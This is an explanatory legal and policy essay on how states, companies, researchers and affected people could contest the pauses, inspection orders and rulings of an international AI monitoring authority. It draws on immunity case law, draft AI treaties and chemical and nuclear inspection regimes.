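# How states, companies and affected people could challenge decisions of an international AI monitoring authority

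## What it means to challenge an international organisation's decision

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty and that has its own legal personality, so it can own buildings, sign contracts and take decisions in its own name. Examples include the United Nations, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. An AI monitoring authority would be an international organisation that verifies limits on AI development. None exists as of December 2026, though several groups have drafted treaties to create one.

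Such a body usually has three levels of authority. All the member states meet periodically, often once a year, to adopt the budget and general rules. A smaller council of member states, often called the Executive Council in arms control, takes the main decisions between those meetings. A permanent staff under a director-general does the daily work. How easily a complainant can get a decision reversed depends on which level took it. A director-general can withdraw an official's letter within hours, but a decision of the Executive Council is a vote of governments, and within the organisation only the full membership can overrule it.

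In most countries, a person who objects to a ministry's decision can take the ministry to court, because a constitution or statute gives judges power over public bodies in general. States have never given an international court similar general power. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decides contested cases only between states, and only where both have accepted its jurisdiction, so companies cannot sue there and nobody can sue an international organisation there. A court or panel can therefore review an organisation's decisions only where a treaty, or a rule made under one, provides for it. For example, the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Case of Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) that disputes between the European Space Agency and a member state can go to arbitration, and that the agency's staff have an Appeals Board.

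### Four kinds of decision and five kinds of complainant

A general rule applies to everyone alike, without naming any particular party. The standard example in AI governance is the compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that may be used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that states would have to revise such thresholds periodically, since better algorithms let developers train a given model with less computing. One proposal it covers, by Miotti and Wasil, would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A company that thinks the threshold is too low has a political complaint, and its best course is to persuade a government to propose a different one.

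A ruling applies the rules to a particular case, such as when the authority refuses a training run, pauses one, or finds that a state has broken the treaty. Rulings would be the part of the authority's work most like an ordinary court's, because each involves a case file, a losing party and, ideally, reasons for the decision.

An inspection order requires a state to let the authority's inspectors into a named site by a set time. A challenge inspection is one made at short notice because someone, usually another state, suspects the site. The state may have only hours to comply, and a later judgment cannot make inspectors forget a company's code or the layout of its machines once they have seen them.

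An authority might also take measures against named people, such as keeping a list of researchers whom member states must bar from certain work. Someone on the list may never have dealt with the authority, and will experience the measure through the actions of an employer, a bank or a border guard.

An invented case illustrates these decisions. A company is pre-training a model, which means setting its parameters for the first time on a large body of data, and plans to use 5×10²³ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are unlawful. The company has approval, but the authority pauses the run halfway through. Its staff suspect that the company started from an older model,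 which would make the run post-training, for which the draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations. They also suspect that the company is doing part of the work in an undeclared second data centre. At another state's request, the Executive Council orders the host state to let inspectors into that data centre within 24 hours. The company denies both allegations.

Several parties now have a grievance, and they want different things. The host state is a party to the treaty, so it is the most likely to have standing, the right to bring a complaint before a given body. It may choose not to bring one, for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the company. The company bears the cost of the pause but has no seat at any meeting. A community may be harmed even though nobody targeted it. For example, inspectors might seal a hall of the data centre, and a local clinic might lose the records system that runs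 there. The head of the training team finds her name on the authority's list. An inspector loses his job for refusing to sign the report on the visit, so his complaint is against his own employer.

### Immunity, and why national courts seldom help

The company's lawyers would probably think first of a national court, but international organisations have immunity, which protects them from being sued there. The usual justification is that an organisation belongs to all its members, so the judges of its host country should not be able to steer it.

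*Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), prepared for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, traces the history of international organisations' immunity from suit. The League of Nations' founding text protected its officials and property but gave the League itself no immunity. It gained immunity through a Swiss agreement of 1926. The UN's members went further and granted the UN immunity from "every form of legal process", which courts and scholars largely read as absolute. Development banks are an exception, since their charters mostly specify where a claimant may sue them. An organisation can also waive its immunity, but as a rule it must do so expressly and for the particular case, and Reinisch found such waivers extremely rare.

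Some national judges have still heard claims, chiefly where the organisation acted like any other business. Reinisch's examples include Italian courts that heard a landlord's claim against the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and the Supreme Court of Nigeria, which heard a builder's claim against the African Reinsurance Corporation. These cases would be of little help to the company in the invented case. Anyone may rent an office or commission a building, but pausing training runs is what an AI monitoring authority would exist to do, and it seems far from commercial.

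#### Waite and Kennedy v. Germany

Another kind of challenge relies on the claimant's right of access to a court. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British systems programmers who had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's (ESA) operations centre in Darmstadt, under contracts with outside firms. In October 1990 one of those firms told them that the arrangement would stop at the end of the year. They sued ESA in the Darmstadt Labour Court, arguing that a German statute on temporary workers had made them ESA's own employees. ESA claimed immunity. Labour courts at three levels upheld that immunity, ESA's Council declined to waive it, and the Federal Constitutional Court would not take the case. The Federal Labour Court added that the constitutional right of recourse against public authority did not apply, because an international organisation is not a public authority under the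 German constitution.

The two men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg against Germany; ESA was not a party to the case. They argued that German judges had denied them the access to a court that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The Court reasoned that a state may limit this right if the limit serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. It accepted that keeping organisations free from interference by single governments is a legitimate aim. A "material factor" in judging proportionality was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and the Court thought they had. The programmers could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which had the power to decide for itself whether they counted as staff, and they could have sought damages from the firms that had hired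 them out. In February 1999 the Court unanimously found no breach.

The claimants lost because they had other ways to seek a remedy, but those alternatives were weak. Nobody knew whether the Appeals Board would have accepted two men whom ESA had never employed directly, and the other option was to sue a contractor rather than ESA itself. The judgment matters because it reasoned that states cannot escape their human rights duties simply by handing a task to an organisation and making it immune, and that a court that grants immunity should consider what else the claimant could have done. Reinisch reports that national courts have taken up the test, that some treat an alternative as a condition of immunity, and that the UN's Human Rights Committee has endorsed the underlying right in a case against the Philippines. A French appeal court had already refused UNESCO immunity in 1997 because the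 claimant would otherwise have had nowhere to bring the claim.

This gives the designers of an AI monitoring authority a selfish reason to offer some form of review, because an authority without one would be easier to sue, at least in Europe. It is uncertain how far the argument applies, since Article 6 covers disputes over "civil rights and obligations". Germany did not contest that an employment claim was such a dispute, but an authority's host state might well contest that a challenge to an order to stop a training run is one. The test also does not apply everywhere. Courts in the United States still treat the UN's immunity as absolute, and in 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed Haitians' claims over the cholera outbreak in their country on that basis.

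#### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

American law is more open to suits against organisations whose immunity does not rest on such a treaty, though the best-known case shows how little a claimant may gain. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit considered a loan the IFC had made for a coal-fired power station at Mundra in Gujarat, India, on condition that the plant's owner meet certain environmental standards. Local residents, joined by a local government body and a group defending fishworkers, sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters. They alleged that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods, and that the IFC had negligently paid out the money without ensuring that the owner met the standards.

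The first question in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* was what the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 meant by giving organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but a 1976 statute reduced it, and claimants can now sue them over commercial activity, among other things. The lower courts read the phrase as meaning the immunity governments had in 1945 and dismissed the case. In February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one, holding that organisations have the immunity that foreign governments have today (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

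The residents still lost when the case returned to the lower courts. To fall under the exception for commercial activity, a suit must be "based upon" such activity in the United States or upon an act performed there in connection with it, and American courts decide this by identifying the core of the complaint. The D.C. Circuit relied on an earlier case about a traveller who had bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured in Austria. The sale of the pass was wrongful only because of what happened on the Austrian railway, so the core of that suit lay in Austria. The court reasoned that the IFC's decisions in Washington were likewise wrongful only because of how others built and ran a plant in India, so the core of the residents' suit lay in India. It reached this conclusion even while assuming that nobody would have built the plant without the IFC's money. It also found that the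 IFC had not waived its immunity, a point that an earlier panel had settled and the Supreme Court had not disturbed.

The court said that it was ruling only on this complaint, and that an organisation need not have committed the last harmful act for a victim to sue. Even so, it is hard to think of a suit by people harmed abroad by a project an organisation financed that would survive the court's reasoning. A company challenging the pause of its training run would face a different obstacle. The company, the data centre and the loss might all be in the United States, but the authority's order would be regulatory rather than commercial, so the exception the residents relied on would not apply.

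The default rule need not apply to an authority. According to Justia's summary of *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the Supreme Court noted that an organisation's charter can always specify a different level of immunity. States negotiating an AI treaty could grant complete or partial immunity, or include a right to sue for certain kinds of damage, and it would be odd for them to leave the matter to a domestic statute from 1945.

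The International Law Commission made the latest attempt to state the general position when it adopted draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Rolf Einar Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, described the bargain behind the text in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026). Immunity "is to be respected", a phrase he said the members chose because they could not agree between "should" and "shall". In return, organisations are to provide for "appropriate modes" of settling disputes with private parties and ensure access to justice. The examples in the text are arbitration and staff tribunals, and an ombudsperson might also be enough.

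The UN's convention on immunities requires it to provide ways of settling disputes over contracts and other private-law matters. That duty would not cover a dispute like one over a training pause ordered by an AI monitoring authority, which is not a private-law matter, but the new guidelines have no such limit. However, the guidelines are recommendations, and the committee did not mean to suggest that organisations must waive immunity or submit to national courts. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the Commission, complained in April that the proposals then under discussion did not adequately address the access problems peculiar to private parties. The committee later added a reference to possible disparity between the two sides, which improves the tone but gives a company or a clinic nothing it could enforce.

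### Six questions for any route of challenge

With national courts mostly closed, a complainant depends on whatever substitute the states or the organisation have set up. These substitutes vary a great deal, and the names they carry (panel, board, tribunal, ombudsperson) are a poor guide to what they can do. Six questions are more useful:

1. Who may complain?
2. Against which act?
3. Before whom?
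4. On what grounds?
5. How fast, and with what suspensive effect?
6. With what result?

ESA's Appeals Board, as its rules stood in the Waite and Kennedy judgment, shows how the answers fit together. Staff, former staff and those who claim through them may complain about any agency decision that affects them, including an implicit one such as a failure to act. The board is independent of the agency. The grounds of review, meaning the faults a reviewer may look for, are breach of the staff rules, of the complainant's terms of appointment or of vested rights. In the invented case, only the dismissed inspector could use a board of this type. The company would need a reviewer who could look into errors of fact, because its whole defence is that the model was new and that the second data centre had no part in the run.

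Lawyers tend to pay too little attention to how long a challenge takes. Waite and Kennedy waited about eight years from their first hearing to the judgment in Strasbourg. The Gujarat residents sued in 2015 and got a final ruling on immunity in 2021, but no judge had decided whether the IFC was negligent. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, would complete the company's entire run in about twelve days. A three-month review would be quick by international standards, but it would still keep the machines idle for several times as long as the run would take.

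Suspensive effect, the rule that a decision does not apply while a challenge to it is pending, is therefore important. If a challenge suspends an order to pause training, the company can finish the training before anyone has decided whether it was lawful. Suspending an inspection order gives the company time to remove whatever is in the data centre. Without suspension, however, the authority's mistakes take full effect, and the complainant can only hope for a remedy afterwards.

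The remedies a reviewer can offer range from very strong to almost none. ESA's board must rescind an unlawful decision and may order the agency to repair the damage, but if rescission would raise major difficulties, it may award compensation instead. Compensation might satisfy a company, if the authority had a budget to pay it from. It would do less for a host state once foreign inspectors had been inside the data centre, and a researcher who wants her name off a list needs a reviewer with the power to remove it. If a reviewer can only make recommendations, the decision stands until the body that made it changes it.

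## What draft AI treaties let anyone contest

In November 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Neither call creates an AI monitoring authority. Only researchers' drafts set out in detail what such an authority might order and who might object.

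Two of these drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the treaty draft) accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters call themselves "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to redo their text, so a missing right of appeal may be an oversight. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a reworked version built around the United States and China (the November agreement), which supplied the training limits in the invented case. An oversight is less likely where the November agreement leaves out a right that the treaty draft included.

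### Who decides, and what they may order

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the usual three levels. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on its 15-member Executive Council, and the conference of all member states would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority.

The November agreement has no conference. Its Executive Council consists at first of the United States and China. Both must agree on every active step, and either can veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. Other states may join the agreement, but they sit on the Council only if its members admit them. They cannot block a change to the agreement, because the Council can amend it alone and need only consider their recommendations. The treaty draft, by contrast, lets a single state defeat an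 amendment by objecting.

| Measure | Treaty draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |
| Pausing a run or a class of runs | The agency | The technical body, subject to either country's veto |
| Having chips powered off | The agency | The technical body, subject to either country's veto |
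| Changing a training limit in an emergency | The director-general for 30 days, then the Council by majority | The director-general for 30 days, then the Council, with either country able to veto |
| Classing research as controlled or banned | The agency's research division | The technical body's research division, subject to either country's veto |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | A majority of the Council | Both Council members |
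| Finding a state in breach | A majority of the Council | Apparently both Council members |

Both texts allow a pause when monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", lasting until the authority considers the run safe. In the hypothetical case, the authority acted on a suspected breach instead. The company could therefore reasonably argue that the authority exceeded its powers, which is one of the most common grounds for review. However, neither text names anyone who would hear that argument.

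Proving its innocence might not help a company much. Under both texts, operators must power off their hardware whenever the authority judges that its verification methods cannot give enough assurance against prohibited use, so a company can lose the use of its machines without having done anything wrong. The authority may also slow the chips down or restrict the connections between them.

General rules can have the same effect on a company as a ruling against it. The director-general may immediately change a training limit for 30 days without the Council's approval if he or she thinks waiting would pose a security risk. The company's whole training run could take less than 30 days, so an emergency change could stop it and lapse without the Council ever voting. The company's only recourse would be a political complaint.

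#### Researchers

The authority's research division would sort restricted research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work. Unusually, the drafts let private researchers and organisations ask the division to clarify where a boundary lies, and the division may move the boundary in response. This could help someone who is unsure whether a project is lawful. But it is only a request to the office that drew the boundary, and the drafts set no deadline for an answer.

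A national agency in each member state would impose penalties. A fined researcher might therefore be able to contest the fine in a national court, an option the company would not have for its pause. National law would determine how far the court could question the international definition behind the fine.

The authority could also interview researchers and monitor their employment. The treaty draft would let it track their "whereabouts" as well. Scher and colleagues dropped that word and added that a researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, which protects researchers unless they fear their home state. Neither text provides for a blacklist like the one in the invented case, but monitoring people's employment requires a list of names. The results go into reports for the Council, and the researcher has no right to see or correct them.

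#### Challenge inspections

Any member state may request a challenge inspection, and the Council may also propose one based on its staff's analysis. Once an inspection is called, the host state has 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state can face at most 20 such inspections a year, though the Council can raise that limit itself.

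Both MIRI texts require a vote in favour before an inspection can go ahead, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as their model, allows one unless its council votes to stop it. The vote gives a host state a chance to lobby, but the state has no right to a hearing beforehand. Its only formal power is to reject inspectors, who need the approval of both the host state and the state that requested the inspection. The authority is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, so most objections would presumably come well in advance. Neither draft settles what happens if a host state rejects every available inspector while the 24 hours run, so a government that wanted to delay an inspection would probably try this first.

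Under the November agreement, the United States and China can each refuse to approve an inspection of their own territory, but every other member must accept an inspection if those two approve it.

### The one express appeal

The treaty draft allows one appeal against how the agency handles applications. A state must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it begins. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency may extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. To balance this, member states "may appeal excessive delays to the Director or the Executive Council".

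The right to appeal against excessive delay is narrow. Only a state may use it, so a company must persuade its government to appeal. It does not cover refusals or pauses. The appeal goes to the head of the organisation causing the delay or to the Council that supervises it. The draft does not define "excessive", set a deadline for the answer or specify what a successful appeal achieves. Without this right, however, the agency could block a run indefinitely by delaying its decision, without formally refusing.

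Scher and colleagues removed the appeal, along with the rule that silence means approval. A run in this range now needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may withhold permission or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the text does not limit refusals to that ground or set a deadline for a decision. An appeal would have been of little use, since it would have gone to a Council made up of the same two governments.

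The veto would be a better remedy than any appeal for some companies. If the technical body paused a run in Texas, the company could ask the US government to veto the order, which it could do the same day if willing. The veto would not bind China's inspectors, who could withhold permission for the company's next run, so the US would probably use its veto only in cases it cared about. A company in France or India would first have to persuade a foreign government to veto the order.

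### Article XI

Both texts put their dispute clause in Article XI, in nearly identical words. A state with a concern about another notifies that state, the director-general and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate, and its request may include a challenge inspection. The Council may have the staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a breach, it may impose extra monitoring, require the offending state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

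This procedure is meant for one state to accuse another, so it is poorly suited to a complaint against the authority. Suppose the host state in the invented case wants to contest the pause. Article XI covers concerns about "the implementation" of the treaty, which is arguably broad enough to include the authority's own conduct. But there is no other state to notify, so the deadlines apply to nobody, and the host state can only ask the Council for help. The measures listed for the Council are aimed at a state that has broken the rules. The list is open-ended, so the Council could presumably lift the pause, but it is not obliged to do so or to compensate anyone.

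The Council would also judge its own work, because it approves challenge inspections, appoints the director-general, supervises the staff who order pauses and decides the disputes that follow. Neither text requires a member to stand aside when its own conduct, or an inspection it requested, is at issue. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the Council of the November agreement as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which is hard to believe of a body with two members. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would judge its own conduct and could apparently block any finding. The 15-member Council is a better judge because no single government controls the outcome, but its decisions would still be made by governments voting.

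The company, the clinic and the researcher have no standing under Article XI. Whistleblowers come closest to an exception, since both texts treat retaliation against them as a breach of the treaty. But the Council determines whether a breach occurred, and a whistleblower has no right to make it decide. Neither text provides for staff disputes such as the dismissed inspector's. Neither text mentions immunity, so whether anyone could sue the authority in a national court would depend on uncertain default rules.

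#### Why the deadlines are so short

The drafters took much of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. They cut this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and If Anyone Builds It adds that even five may be too long. Scher and colleagues also want speed because they hope states will wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions. The drafters left out the convention's reference to the International Court of Justice.

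The reason is good, but the deadlines do not ensure that its aim is met. They bind the accused state, while the Council has no deadline for the ruling that everyone is supposed to wait for.

Under both texts, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, and other states may take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence of that aim. If the company in the invented case did start from an older model, its run is five times over the limit for post-training, so a mistake about where the model's parameters came from could expose the host state to attack. The drafts describe force as a last resort and have the Council review each action for necessity and proportionality, but only afterwards, and they provide no procedure for rebutting the assumption before other states act.

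The host state also could not easily escape by withdrawing from the treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that period, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

The drafters would probably reply that the money lost by wrongly pausing a run is minor compared with the catastrophe that might follow from wrongly permitting one. If one shares their view of the danger, this is a strong argument against giving challenges suspensive effect. It is a much weaker argument against allowing review at all, because an independent body could examine a pause while the machines stayed off. Scher and colleagues also worry that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions for little benefit. They propose careful review before major changes to the agreement, a review their text assigns to the Council.

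### Other proposals

Some plans would produce different kinds of decision. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and others, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. A moratorium would mean fewer individual rulings because developers would have no permits to apply for, but someone would still have to decide which models count as the most powerful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify national systems of AI regulation. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Refusing a certificate would hurt every company in the country that needed those chips, including companies that had broken no rules, and only their government could correct the fault.

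The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models. A developer above a compute threshold would have to convince these institutes that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If it failed, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal includes no appeal and no body for settling disputes, yet a company might be better off under it than under either MIRI text. A national government would give the order to stop, and a company can often sue a government in that country's courts without facing an international organisation's immunity. However, institutes would be expected to accept one another's test results. Evidence would therefore be the difficulty, because a judge in one country might have to assess a pause that rests on secret tests in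 another.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a separate body for disputes, called the "Adjudicator". It would sit alongside a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets and enforces standards, and a joint laboratory. Developers of moderately risky systems would need a licence, normally from a national body accredited by the agency. In countries without such a body, the agency could issue licences itself. Two companies refused a licence on identical facts might therefore have very different rights, because one could sue its national regulator while the other would face an international organisation protected by immunity.

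The Adjudicator would hear disputes between member states and cases from countries whose own law is inadequate, for example because they have no rules on liability for harm. The latter role might give private claimants a hearing, although a liability claim would more naturally be against a developer than against the agency. The paper is explicitly preliminary and does not specify who could bring a case or how long a case might take. The Adjudicator would send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement.

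## Stopping or narrowing an inspection before it happens

Someone who objects to an inspection order needs a way to stop or narrow it within hours or days. Existing treaties offer a quick vote by other governments and a right to shield secrets during the visit, and in some places a judge must approve entry. A state can also refuse the inspection, as North Korea did in 1993.

### The twelve-hour vote

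Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state may ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. Preparations begin once the director-general has checked that the request is complete. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

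The Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state facing it may take part, but stopping it still requires 31 votes. If both states have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain.

The grounds for stopping an inspection are also narrow. The Council must consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, so an honest mistake in the request is not enough.

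Under this rule, the host state in the invented case would have half a day to persuade 31 governments that the request was improper. The requesting state could point out that the authority's own staff suspected the second data centre, so the request would be hard to call frivolous. The company might have an excellent answer to the allegation, but it would have no right to address the Council, which would be voting on whether the request was improper, not on whether the allegation was true.

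The host state gets another chance to challenge the request after the inspection, when the Council must review whether the request fell within the convention's scope and whether the other state abused its right to make it. Both states may take part. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether the state that made the request should bear some of the cost. This might discourage a government from using inspections to harass a rival, but it would not compensate the company for anything the inspectors had learned.

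### Treaties that require a vote in favour

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, reverses the default by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. A suspected state can therefore block an inspection if 22 members vote against it, abstain or stay away. The treaty does not stop that state from voting if it has a seat. The state normally has up to 72 hours to explain the suspicious event before the Council decides. The penalties for a frivolous or abusive request go further than in the chemical treaty, since the Council may suspend the requesting state's right to ask for inspections or to serve on the Council.

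The slower procedure suits inspections for nuclear tests because the evidence lasts. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity in the rock, and radioactive gas may seep out for weeks, so inspectors lose fairly little evidence during four days of debate. The same delay could do more harm to an AI inspection, because an operator can erase the records of a training run in minutes.

The AI drafts nevertheless follow the nuclear treaty. The If Anyone Builds It treaty draft requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which has 15 members, to approve an inspection. The Council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could be enough if the majority were of those present. But eight is the better reading, because the draft uses the words "present and voting" for changes to training limits and leaves them out for inspections.

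| Treaty | Council members | Votes needed | If the votes split evenly | May the inspected state vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | 31 to stop an inspection | It goes ahead | No |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 51 | 30 to start one | It does not go ahead | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Treaty draft | 15 | 8 to start one | It does not go ahead | Yes, if it has a seat |
| November agreement | 2 at first | Both to start one | It does not go ahead | Yes, if it has a seat |

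The voting rule matters most for the five states with permanent seats under the treaty draft. Each could vote on an inspection of its own territory, and to stop it would need only seven other members to withhold their support.

A seat on the Council also gives a suspected state early warning. The state has 24 hours to grant access once the authority calls the inspection, but the authority cannot call it until the Council has voted, and the treaty draft sets no deadline for the vote. Under the draft, the Council must also seek consensus for 24 hours before voting on "matters of substance". That clause appears among the rules for changing technical limits, but if it also covers inspections, a suspected state with a seat gets at least one more day of warning. The chemical treaty handles this better by letting the state that requests an inspection withhold the exact location until 12 hours before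 the inspectors are due in the country. The Council and the suspected state then learn the location at the same time.

In the invented case, the host state's best chance of stopping the inspection outright is the vote under the treaty draft, because members may vote against the inspection for any reason. They might accept the company's explanation or want a favour from the host state. This freedom also means that a company in an unpopular country could be inspected despite an equally good explanation.

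### From notice to entry

Once the 12 hours for a vote have passed, the host state of a chemical inspection can no longer lawfully stop it, but can still slow it down. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable, which runs from the inspectors' arrival at an agreed airport or other point of entry. For a site the state has never declared, the latest times are as follows.

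| Hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | What the host state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | Received the request and the location of the site |
| 12 | Started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the boundary in the request or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they may watch the exits and take samples |
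| 108 | Let the inspectors inside |

The long gap before entry leaves time to argue about the boundary. The host state may propose a wider one that encloses the whole area in the request, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. If they fail, the wider boundary stands, but the host state must still let the inspectors into the original area by the 108th hour. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a state can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days without breaking the rules. The delay can therefore be longer at a site the state has hidden than at most declared sites, where inspectors should be inside within about 39 hours of the notice. At those declared sites, they must reach the boundary within a day of arriving, and the briefing there may take no more than three hours.

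Five days would be far too long in the invented case. When the authority paused the run, the company still had half of it to do, and a thousand H100 chips in the second data centre could finish that half in about six days at half speed. They would do most of the remaining work before the inspectors came in. In the 24 hours in the AI drafts, they could do about a sixth of it.

An operator could still erase evidence under a shorter deadline. Watching the exits makes sense for chemicals, which have to leave by road and may leave traces in the soil or drains. The AI drafts copy this measure and, unlike the chemical treaty, do not exempt people from searches, but a model can be sent out of a building over a cable. Unless the authority already has monitoring equipment on the site, any notice long enough for the host state to object is also long enough for the operator to delete the files. This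 is a strong argument for ordering the operator to preserve its records from the moment of notice, so that an objection could take a day or two without ruining the inspection. The treaty draft contains no such order.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors may enter, but the host state negotiates with them over what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may restrict sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to enter only a certain share of the buildings, which they choose at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also refuse to admit an observer from the state that requested the inspection, but the final report must record the refusal.

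In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods, collect only facts relevant to the suspicion and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, the OPCW occasionally uses "blinding software", which shows inspectors only whether a given chemical is present.

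This would help the company with one of the two allegations against it. Inspectors might not need to read any code to find out whether the second data centre took part in the run. Measurements of power use, heat and network traffic, which the treaty draft lists as ways of monitoring declared sites, could show whether the chips were training a model at all. If they were idle or serving customers, the company would have cleared itself of that allegation while revealing few of its secrets.

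The other allegation, that the company started from an older model, is much harder to test while sensitive equipment is covered. Inspectors would probably want to see the model's early checkpoints (saved copies of its parameters) and the training code, or to rerun part of the training themselves. The company most wants to hide these things. Logging off the computers, a modest precaution at a chemical plant, would leave nothing to inspect at a data centre. An AI treaty would need its own version of blinding software, perhaps a program that compares two sets of parameters on a sealed machine and reports only whether one came from the other. Both sides would have to trust the program before the dispute began.

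The treaty draft does not give the host state a right to cover anything during a challenge inspection. Inspectors are expected to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Both expectations concern what inspectors do after they have seen the secrets, and the draft does not provide for anyone to check whether they comply.

The right to managed access belongs to the state, so the company depends on its government to use it well. Before the inspectors enter, site staff brief them on the layout, and the state may point out sensitive areas. This meeting is the company's best opportunity to influence the visit. The clinic whose records are in the building has no role in managed access or the briefing. The chemical treaty says inspectors watching the exits may not "unreasonably hamper" a site's normal operation. A similar rule for the inspection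 itself would give the host state grounds to insist that the clinic's machines stay on.

The state also has some control over what others learn after an inspection. Inspectors must show it a draft of the final report within 20 days, and the state may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the OPCW. The OPCW's staff should accept such requests where possible, but they make the decision.

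### Why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of August 2025, although the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of chemical industry sites by then, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The Council has therefore never held a twelve-hour vote, and managed access under Part X has only taken place in exercises.

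One explanation is that states found other tools. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) notes that the drafters designed the procedure for a different political environment. Over the previous decade, governments had instead asked for missions tailored to particular events in Syria, Britain, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), judged that the OPCW had successfully managed a range of failures to carry out the convention, through informal clarification, technical help and other responses.

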